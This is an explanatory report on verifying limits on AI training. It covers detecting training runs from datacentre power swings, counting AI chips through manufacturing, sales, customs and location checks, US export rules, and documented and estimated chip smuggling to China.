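In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, draw on measurements from real training jobs to explain why a data centre's power use rises and falls during a large training run. Each chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The chips then pool their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can begin the next step until all have finished. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating, but little more than idle power while exchanging results. Because the chips switch between the two at the same time, the power use of the whole data centre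 rises and falls with them. Power use dips for longer when the system saves a copy of the model.

For an H100, the drop is about 80 per cent and almost instantaneous, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for a new type of power supply. In the earlier example of a run on 10,000 H100s, the chips' demand would repeatedly fall from 7 megawatts to 1.4 and climb back for seventeen days. The swings grow with the number of chips and can reach hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs. In the trace that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Utilities care about this because long transmission lines and some generators have natural frequencies in or near that range, so a steady rhythm could build up damaging oscillations.

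Inference should draw power more steadily than training, because a data centre that serves a chatbot handles many unrelated requests on separate groups of chips, and the ups and downs in their power use largely cancel out. A strong, regular pulse in power use across tens of megawatts would therefore be good evidence of training, or at least of one very large synchronised job.

### Who can measure the swings

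An instrument needs to take at least six readings a second to detect a swing at 3 cycles per second. Utilities normally compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues, and averaging over one interval would hide dozens or even thousands of swings. Grid operators also have faster instruments, called phasor measurement units, at some points on the transmission network. Operators have already noticed such swings. The CIGRE US National Committee lists one oscillation caused by a computing load in ERCOT's area and another caused by data centres in Dominion's.

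The site's owner can measure power pulses best, but ordinary building equipment is too slow. Meta's monitoring system reads critical electrical equipment at most once every three seconds, and Meta's engineers found power monitoring too slow to react to individual pulses. The chips' own sensors are much faster. Inspectors could get similar data from a meter installed with the owner's consent.

An outsider might be able to detect training from voltage alone. NVIDIA notes that other customers on the grid can experience sudden changes in a data centre's load as spikes or sags in their voltage, so a recorder plugged into a nearby socket could in principle pick up a training job's rhythm. It would also pick up large motors and faults in the area, and the signal would weaken with distance. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster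 ripples of 5 to 30 cycles per second within the high-power phase, but also mentions a lack of real-world data on such fluctuations. Anyone trying to recognise training from a distance would also lack that data.

### Whether smoothing hides them

Data centre operators have good reasons to remove the swings, whether or not they have anything to hide. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods.

Three methods can smooth the swings in a training job's power use. The first is software that gives idle chips pointless arithmetic to do whenever their power use dips. One version, Firefly, could keep a chip at full power and slowed training by less than 5 per cent, but it wasted energy and needed other processors to monitor the chips. The second is a feature of the GB200 that stops the chip's power use from falling below a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90 per cent of the chip's rated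 power, the job used 10.5 per cent more energy. Brief peaks above the rated power are still possible, so power use can still vary by at least a fifth of the rated power, which is too much for a utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts. The third method stores energy in the racks during the dips and releases it during the peaks, which wastes little energy but requires extra equipment. The paper recommends combining storage with one of the chip-level methods.

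At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues have since used software that runs dummy calculations all the time and backs off when the real job needs the chip. Engineers could switch it on with a single setting, and it reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. On a cluster the size of a whole data centre region, it "completely mitigated" the training pulses. Storage can have a similar effect. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that turns an 80 per cent drop in a rack's power into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds.

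A regular pulse in a site's power draw is therefore evidence of training, but its absence does little to rule training out. The pulse is also likely to become rarer, because the bodies that protect the grid want sites to eliminate it. In May 2026 a NERC working group published voluntary guidance on loads that change rapidly or oscillate, described in Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, and mandatory standards are coming. An owner who smooths the power draw to hide training could truthfully say that the utility had asked for the smoothing.

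The beginning and end of a job are harder to hide. Choukse and colleagues point out that storage would have to be very large and expensive to cover a full ramp up or down, so operators limit the speed of the change instead. Someone with access to the meter could therefore still see the load rise by tens of megawatts over some minutes and fall again weeks later. That pattern would fit a training run, but also a large batch of inference or a maintenance shutdown, and an owner could obscure it by running other work between jobs.

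In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it is probably difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They think it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record how much power each kind of work draws over time on those particular machines. Without that access, heat and electricity data can usually show that a site is drawing power, and sometimes roughly how much, but seldom what the power is used for.

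## Counting chips from factory to owner

Satellite images and heat readings are of little use until an observer knows where to look. Counting chips avoids this problem because almost all advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories. An observer who knew how many chips the factories made, and who received them, could tell that some were missing without finding the building they were in. In practice, companies keep most of the necessary records private and publish only totals, from which analysts try to estimate the number of chips.

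### The supply chain and its records

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon wafers. The chip manufacturer TSMC uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, supplies the dies with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins dies and memory into a single package using a process called CoWoS. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and ship them to data centres, either directly or through distributors.

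| Step | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Orders, service visits, export licences | ASML, Dutch government |
| Logic dies | Wafer orders, checks on the designer | TSMC, chip designers |
| Memory | Shipments to packagers and designers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | Capacity booked by each designer | TSMC, other packaging firms |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the chips in each server | Assemblers, chip designers |
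| Sale and shipment | Invoices, licences, customs declarations | Distributors, customs offices |
| Data centre | Asset registers, rental contracts | Owners, cloud companies |

A verifier with access to the records of five or six firms could cover most of the world's chip production. After assembly, many more parties handle the chips, and the verifier can lose track of them at any resale.

Governments already require some firms to check their customers. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an export-control rule for chip factories and packaging firms, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer is approved or the factory overcomes the presumption in another way. A shell company that orders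 AI chips under a false description therefore has to pass the manufacturer's checks.

### Estimating sales from company accounts

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI chip sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that chip companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch has to use a different method for each company.

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price. AMD, for example, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, but it has disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year, the MI300X, sold for an estimated $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold no other AI chips, $5 billion would mean between 333,000 and 500,000 chips, so uncertainty about the price alone makes the higher count 50 per cent larger than the lower one.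 Epoch must also estimate how sales were divided among models with different prices and speeds. It runs the calculation many times with values drawn from each plausible range, and reports the median and the spread. For some quarters, the revenue is also uncertain. AMD's AI chip revenue in the third quarter of 2025 could have been from about $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom handles their production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year. It has said that custom processors account for roughly 65 to 70 per cent of its AI chip revenue, which puts custom processor revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Epoch estimates Google's share of that, then works out a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.

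Amazon's chips are harder to count because Amazon mostly rents them out or uses them itself. You and colleagues start from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, and estimate that these had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge this to be roughly half of all the Trainium2 chips deployed, so they estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a range of 2 million to 3 million.

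The count for the two sites comes partly from satellite images, so Epoch's estimate of Amazon's chip sales isn't independent of its data centre database. An error in the images could affect both, and could also distort Epoch's 45 per cent figure for the database's coverage, which depends on them.

Sales figures also can't show when a chip comes into use. Weeks or months can pass between AMD booking a sale and a customer switching the chip on, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Under a cap on chips in use, a verifier would have to find out whether a missing chip was hidden or still in a warehouse.

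### Checking sales against memory and packaging

An H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If memory makers could have supplied only four million, an estimate that a million H100s were sold must be too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a database that applies this reasoning to memory, CoWoS packaging and TSMC's most advanced wafers. The database estimates how much of each went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and compares the results with outside estimates of supply.

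Epoch AI is fairly confident in its annual figures because they agree with several outside estimates, including those from JP Morgan and TrendForce. The quarterly figures are noisier. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 per cent of the memory supply went to none of the four designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect, but the remainder also includes memory for any other legitimate buyer. Unexplained memory could in principle reveal that someone was secretly building AI chips, but only if the quantity was large enough to stand out from the ordinary errors in the estimates.

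Packaging data can also mislead. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. A more recent estimate by You and colleagues is about 2 million. A verifier who had treated the bank's figure as a ceiling would have missed at least 600,000 chips.

Public data also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, even a perfect year-old count would include less than two-fifths of current capacity. Sales estimates appear sooner. By early November 2026, Epoch had estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100e.

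### Assigning chips to owners

In figures used in a July 2026 paper, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, can be traced to an owning company. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to ordinary smaller buyers that analysts haven't identified, but that is still a large number for anyone checking a limit on training. Even if each chip were only a quarter as fast as an H100, they would be enough for over 100 clusters like the one in the seventeen-day example.

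Epoch AI's own ownership data give shares of computing power, which aren't directly comparable with shares of chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds other large cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a single group, so Epoch can assign somewhat more than 71 per cent of capacity to a named company or group.

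Concentration at this level would make inspections easier, since an agreement with five companies would cover most of the world's capacity. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes. Amazon, for instance, owns the 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in Indiana and Mississippi, so an outsider checking a promise by Anthropic would need to see the rental contracts.

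### Following chips through customs

Customs records offer a separate way to find out where chips go. Importers and exporters must declare what they ship, and governments publish the totals by product and trading partner. Epoch launched a database of AI chip imports in October 2026 that combines these records with data on domestic production. The basic calculation for a country is

chips retained = imports − exports + domestic production,

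where exports include re-exports, meaning goods that a country imports and sends on.

The first difficulty is choosing the product codes. Most countries share a system of six-digit codes and can add further digits of their own. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from a publisher of trade data, uses code 854231 for AI chips and code 847180 for servers, but describes both only as proxies. The first code covers all processors and controllers, including those in phones and cars. World imports under it came to $304 billion in 2023, compared with $35 billion under the server code. World Trade Atlas, a personal website, describes the same problem with broader groups of codes. The code may also differ depending on whether an AI chip crosses a border on its own, on a circuit board or inside a server.

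More detailed national codes help somewhat. *Trade in AI-Related Products* uses a language model to select the ten-digit US codes that cover goods for building and running AI infrastructure. By that measure, these goods made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025, and Mexico and Taiwan together accounted for about half of US trade in them. But even a ten-digit code does not identify a particular model of chip.

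Counting only loose chips can greatly understate a country's chip imports. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15 per cent of the world's chip production, net of exports, to match what it uses. US customs records for 2023 show chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3 per cent of world imports, probably because most chips arrive inside finished products such as servers and phones.

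Re-exports cause the opposite error. UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen appears as two exports. Unless analysts subtract the chips that leave Hong Kong, they will count the same chip in both places.

Analysts can compare one country's trade records with its partner's, a method called mirror statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these add a few per cent and cannot explain a sixfold difference. Goods that only passed through Malaysia might explain some of the gap, since a country may leave them out of its export figures.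 Juniewicz considers the pattern consistent with smuggling.

The comparison worked because the Chinese importers were evading American restrictions and had little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs. Under an international limit on computing power, the importing country might also want to hide such a shipment, and then both sets of records could be false.

Finally, analysts have to convert dollars into computing power, which again requires an estimate of price. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that summarises the database, reports that the US share was between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China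 received an estimated 18 per cent of the chips by number, so an analyst who counted chips without considering their speed would overestimate its share of computing power by a factor of almost two.

These totals leave out chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips in other countries provided roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. In April its estimate had been over a third. ChinaTalk changed its model in the meantime, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies rented less.

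### Registries and location checks

All of these methods estimate totals after the fact. A chip registry would instead record each chip. The manufacturer would enter the chip's serial number when it left the factory, and every seller would have to report the new owner and location. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, argues that existing laws make detailed data on smuggling difficult to collect, and compulsory reports of transfers would supply some of the missing data.

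Inspectors could test such a registry by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of its registered chips elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see *n* chips, chosen at random by serial number, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 59 chips, this is 95 per cent, and it is nearly the same whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. The method works only if the owner has no time to bring the missing chips back and inspectors can tell genuine serial numbers from copied ones. A registry would also miss chips from makers that did not take part, and chips sold before it began would be hard to add.

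Location checks could make it harder to move chips between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Even if the signal travelled by radio at the speed of light, the chip could be no more than 750 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would rule out mainland China, but it would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or southern Malaysia.

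An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer unless the chip's secret key has been copied to another device. A slow reply therefore proves little, and a chip disconnected from the network sends no reply at all. For the check to work, the rules must treat a prolonged lack of replies as a reason to inspect. A successful check confirms where the chip is, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

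The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required restricted chips to have a means of verifying their location before they could be exported. It would also have required exporters to report evidence that chips had been diverted. In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that can estimate the location of a customer's chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so it could help an honest owner provide evidence of compliance but would do little to expose a smuggler.

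### The US rule of November 2026

The US government has started to demand records about who uses chips as well as who buys them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although ChinaTalk reads the current wording as excluding those inside the United States.

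Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) and confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 760 and to the 750 that UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* attributes to TechCrunch.

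That threshold is very low compared with what satellites can find. The chips themselves would draw about half a megawatt, while the Federation of American Scientists limits its guide to sites of at least 50 megawatts. Running at a third of their peak speed, the chips would need about seven and a half months to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The rule also adds together the capacity of linked data centres that work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings.

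The US government will have to enforce such a low limit mostly through paperwork. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers and their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use when this information is missing. A data centre that starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered needs a licence at that point. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one.

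The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely places for diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden or unrecorded destination). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. In the five named countries, buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported every month. These reports could give the US government a partial registry of transfers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anyone with both figures could check whether a site's electricity use was plausible for its declared number of chips.

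The customer records would help a verifier most, because they could connect a chip's owner with its user. But they will cover only some customers, and they show who a customer is better than how the customer uses the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. A company could rent chips for such a system and use them to train a language model instead, and checking who owns the company would not reveal the change. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

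### Chips made in China

Chips that China both makes and uses never cross a border, so no customs office records them. The main producer is Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the country's leading domestic AI processors. For these, You and colleagues rely on outside analysts, who disagree widely about production in 2025:

| Source | Estimated Ascend production in 2025 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 805,000 |
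| Bernstein, a broker | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 |

Epoch uses a figure of about 800,000 chips, following SemiAnalysis, which gives the most detail. It converts this to 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because if the Commerce Department were right, the total would be under 160,000 H100e even if every chip were the faster of Huawei's two models. You and colleagues suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain much of the gap, but they do not confirm it.

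Foreign suppliers' records still give some information about Chinese production. Huawei depended on logic dies from TSMC and on imported memory until the US tightened its controls, so records of those shipments help set an upper bound on how many chips it could have made. Stockpiles make this bound less useful over time, because a memory stack bought in 2024 can go into a chip finished much later. As Chinese factories replace foreign parts, outside observers will lose this evidence too.

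China's output of AI chips is small by world standards. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Legal imports could be larger than China's own output. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that a set of orders for Nvidia's H200 chips would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in the year. These imports would be well documented, since the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The conditions also cap sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

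Even a small share of the world's chips can leave a serious gap in a limit on training. Huawei's 2025 production, as estimated by Epoch, would fill 53 clusters of 10,000 H100e, the size in the seventeen-day example. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's known AI clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country discloses little about its computing infrastructure. For an upper bound, a verifier would need production records from Huawei and its suppliers, which only those companies or the Chinese government could provide.

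## What chip smuggling cases show about supply-chain tracking

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions gave smugglers a strong incentive to move chips there, and the known cases are the best available test of how well anyone can track chips in practice. The most useful facts in each case are how many chips went missing, which record revealed the loss and how long that took. Much of the evidence consists of allegations that no court has ruled on.

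### The Supermicro servers

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* also lists as defendants Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors accuse all three of conspiring to send servers to China without the necessary licences.

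According to the indictment, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought a total of about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Others then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors give a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of how much computing power smugglers have taken to China, quotes their allegation that the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China.

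Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming that half were B200s. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip about two and a half times as fast as the H100. At the same rate, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. A single buyer with all 16,000 chips in one data centre could have finished the 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example in about six days.

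The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun helped set up non-working "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect equipment that was already in China. Prosecutors say the conspirators had moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. An inspector who checked a random sample of serial numbers would therefore have found nothing wrong unless the check included switching the machines on. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, which gave prosecutors evidence that invoices and customs forms would not have contained.

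The alleged scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the charges became public. The authorities knew something sooner, since Epoch mentions that the Commerce Department put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. Even so, the arrests came ten months after the spring 2025 shipments.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge had set Liaw's trial for 2 November. The trial has since moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), but the new date rests on that one report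 from a small news site.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men, and in August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the arrangement. Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but the total amount and the roles of the other two men remain allegations.

### Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, came under suspicion partly because it had imported more GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's data centres. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which is about 50,000, or 37 per cent, fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

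Some of the 50,000 may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch assumes in its model that anywhere from zero to 50,000 were diverted to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales, according to the official timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

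Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of the company's known imports, that would pay for about 23,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were newer models. Megaspeed could have bought them from someone else, since news reports name Aivres, a server maker, as another of its suppliers. A manufacturer's products may therefore still reach a suspect customer after the manufacturer stops selling to it.

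In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to listed companies and will normally not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim to have proved that any had occurred. The listing came about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after the inspection. The US authorities have not disclosed any charges against Megaspeed, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*, though the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore is also investigating the company, and Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

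Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could explain much of the gap, but the Supermicro case gives investigators good reason to check the machines directly. Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary a mistake and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

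Loan documents provided separate evidence. They showed that a company at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs, as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built it. Gigabyte then matched serial numbers from the site to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte says it does not know how the equipment reached Shanghai. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), and it is not yet clear whether the United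 States had permitted the shipment.

In this case, journalists and a manufacturer used a loan filing and a serial number to trace particular machines across at least two borders in about a year. They could trace them because the borrower had described the rack in a public document. The method is precise, but the documents cover only a few machines at a data centre that may hold many more.

### Smaller cases and public records

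The delays are just as long in some smaller cases. On 25 March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). The department alleges that the conspiracy began in May 2023, nearly three years earlier, and that the defendants named Thai companies as the buyers. In another case, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal is evidence that 1,776 GPUs reached China, and it is far stronger than the evidence for most of the larger quantities.

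Nvidia's own checks did not always help detect smuggling. A broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site in person, but they were there to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the chips in its count of smuggled hardware.

Epoch lists twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that computing power, so the total depends heavily on one indictment that has not gone to trial and one inventory discrepancy.

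Researchers can also search public records without waiting for an indictment or a news story. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, did this in a study published in September. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

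At the price the universities paid, $13.4 million would buy about 440 chips, so the two searches together found only about 500. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name. That is surely right, but it is impossible to tell from 500 chips whether the true number is 50,000 or a million. The study is better evidence of which routes smugglers use than of how many chips they move.

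### Estimating what nobody has found

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken AI chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Someone has to divert each smuggled chip from its legal route, and someone else usually sells it in China, so Epoch modelled the total in two ways, from diversions and from sales, and combined the results.

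The diversion model starts with the known cases. It reduces their total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for cases that nobody has found. In simplified form,

smuggled computing power = known cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate.

Epoch assumes, for example, that Supermicro servers worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion went to China. It also discounts reports in general for inaccuracy, assuming a median accuracy of 80 per cent. The model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

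Most of the width comes from the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to public notice. Epoch assumes a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 10 to 80 (a footnote gives 10 to 60). With a detection rate of 25 per cent, a total of 530,000 H100e means that about 130,000 from the known cases really reached China. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate gives these totals:

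| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 25% | 530,000 H100e |
| 60% | 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | 165,000 H100e |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, and the top of the model's full interval is about nine times the bottom, so better information about the known cases would narrow the estimate only a little.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch bases its assumed rate on estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), which it considers closer parallels than drug smuggling. The comparison is reasonable, since chip smugglers also have to falsify company records, but the most important number in the model is still based on data about other crimes.

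The resale model avoids this problem by starting from the market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, and Epoch's interval for the number of sellers that year is 38 to 150. Its interval for a typical seller's annual volume is 204 to 12,000 chips, a sixtyfold range. The model then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

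Epoch combines the models by drawing random values from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the diversion model. Epoch acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval, and the combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limit of either model. The narrower interval would be more convincing if the models used separate evidence, but some cases appear in both, and servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China may be among those in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch also considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, although its diversion model gives a fair chance that the total is lower.

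### Why the estimates agree

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch's. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled two routes, one in which shell companies buy small batches from resellers and one in which cloud companies act as fronts for larger orders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the count through 2025. The intervals in the table are Epoch's 90 per cent intervals.

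| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Computing power smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Takes CNAS's median | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

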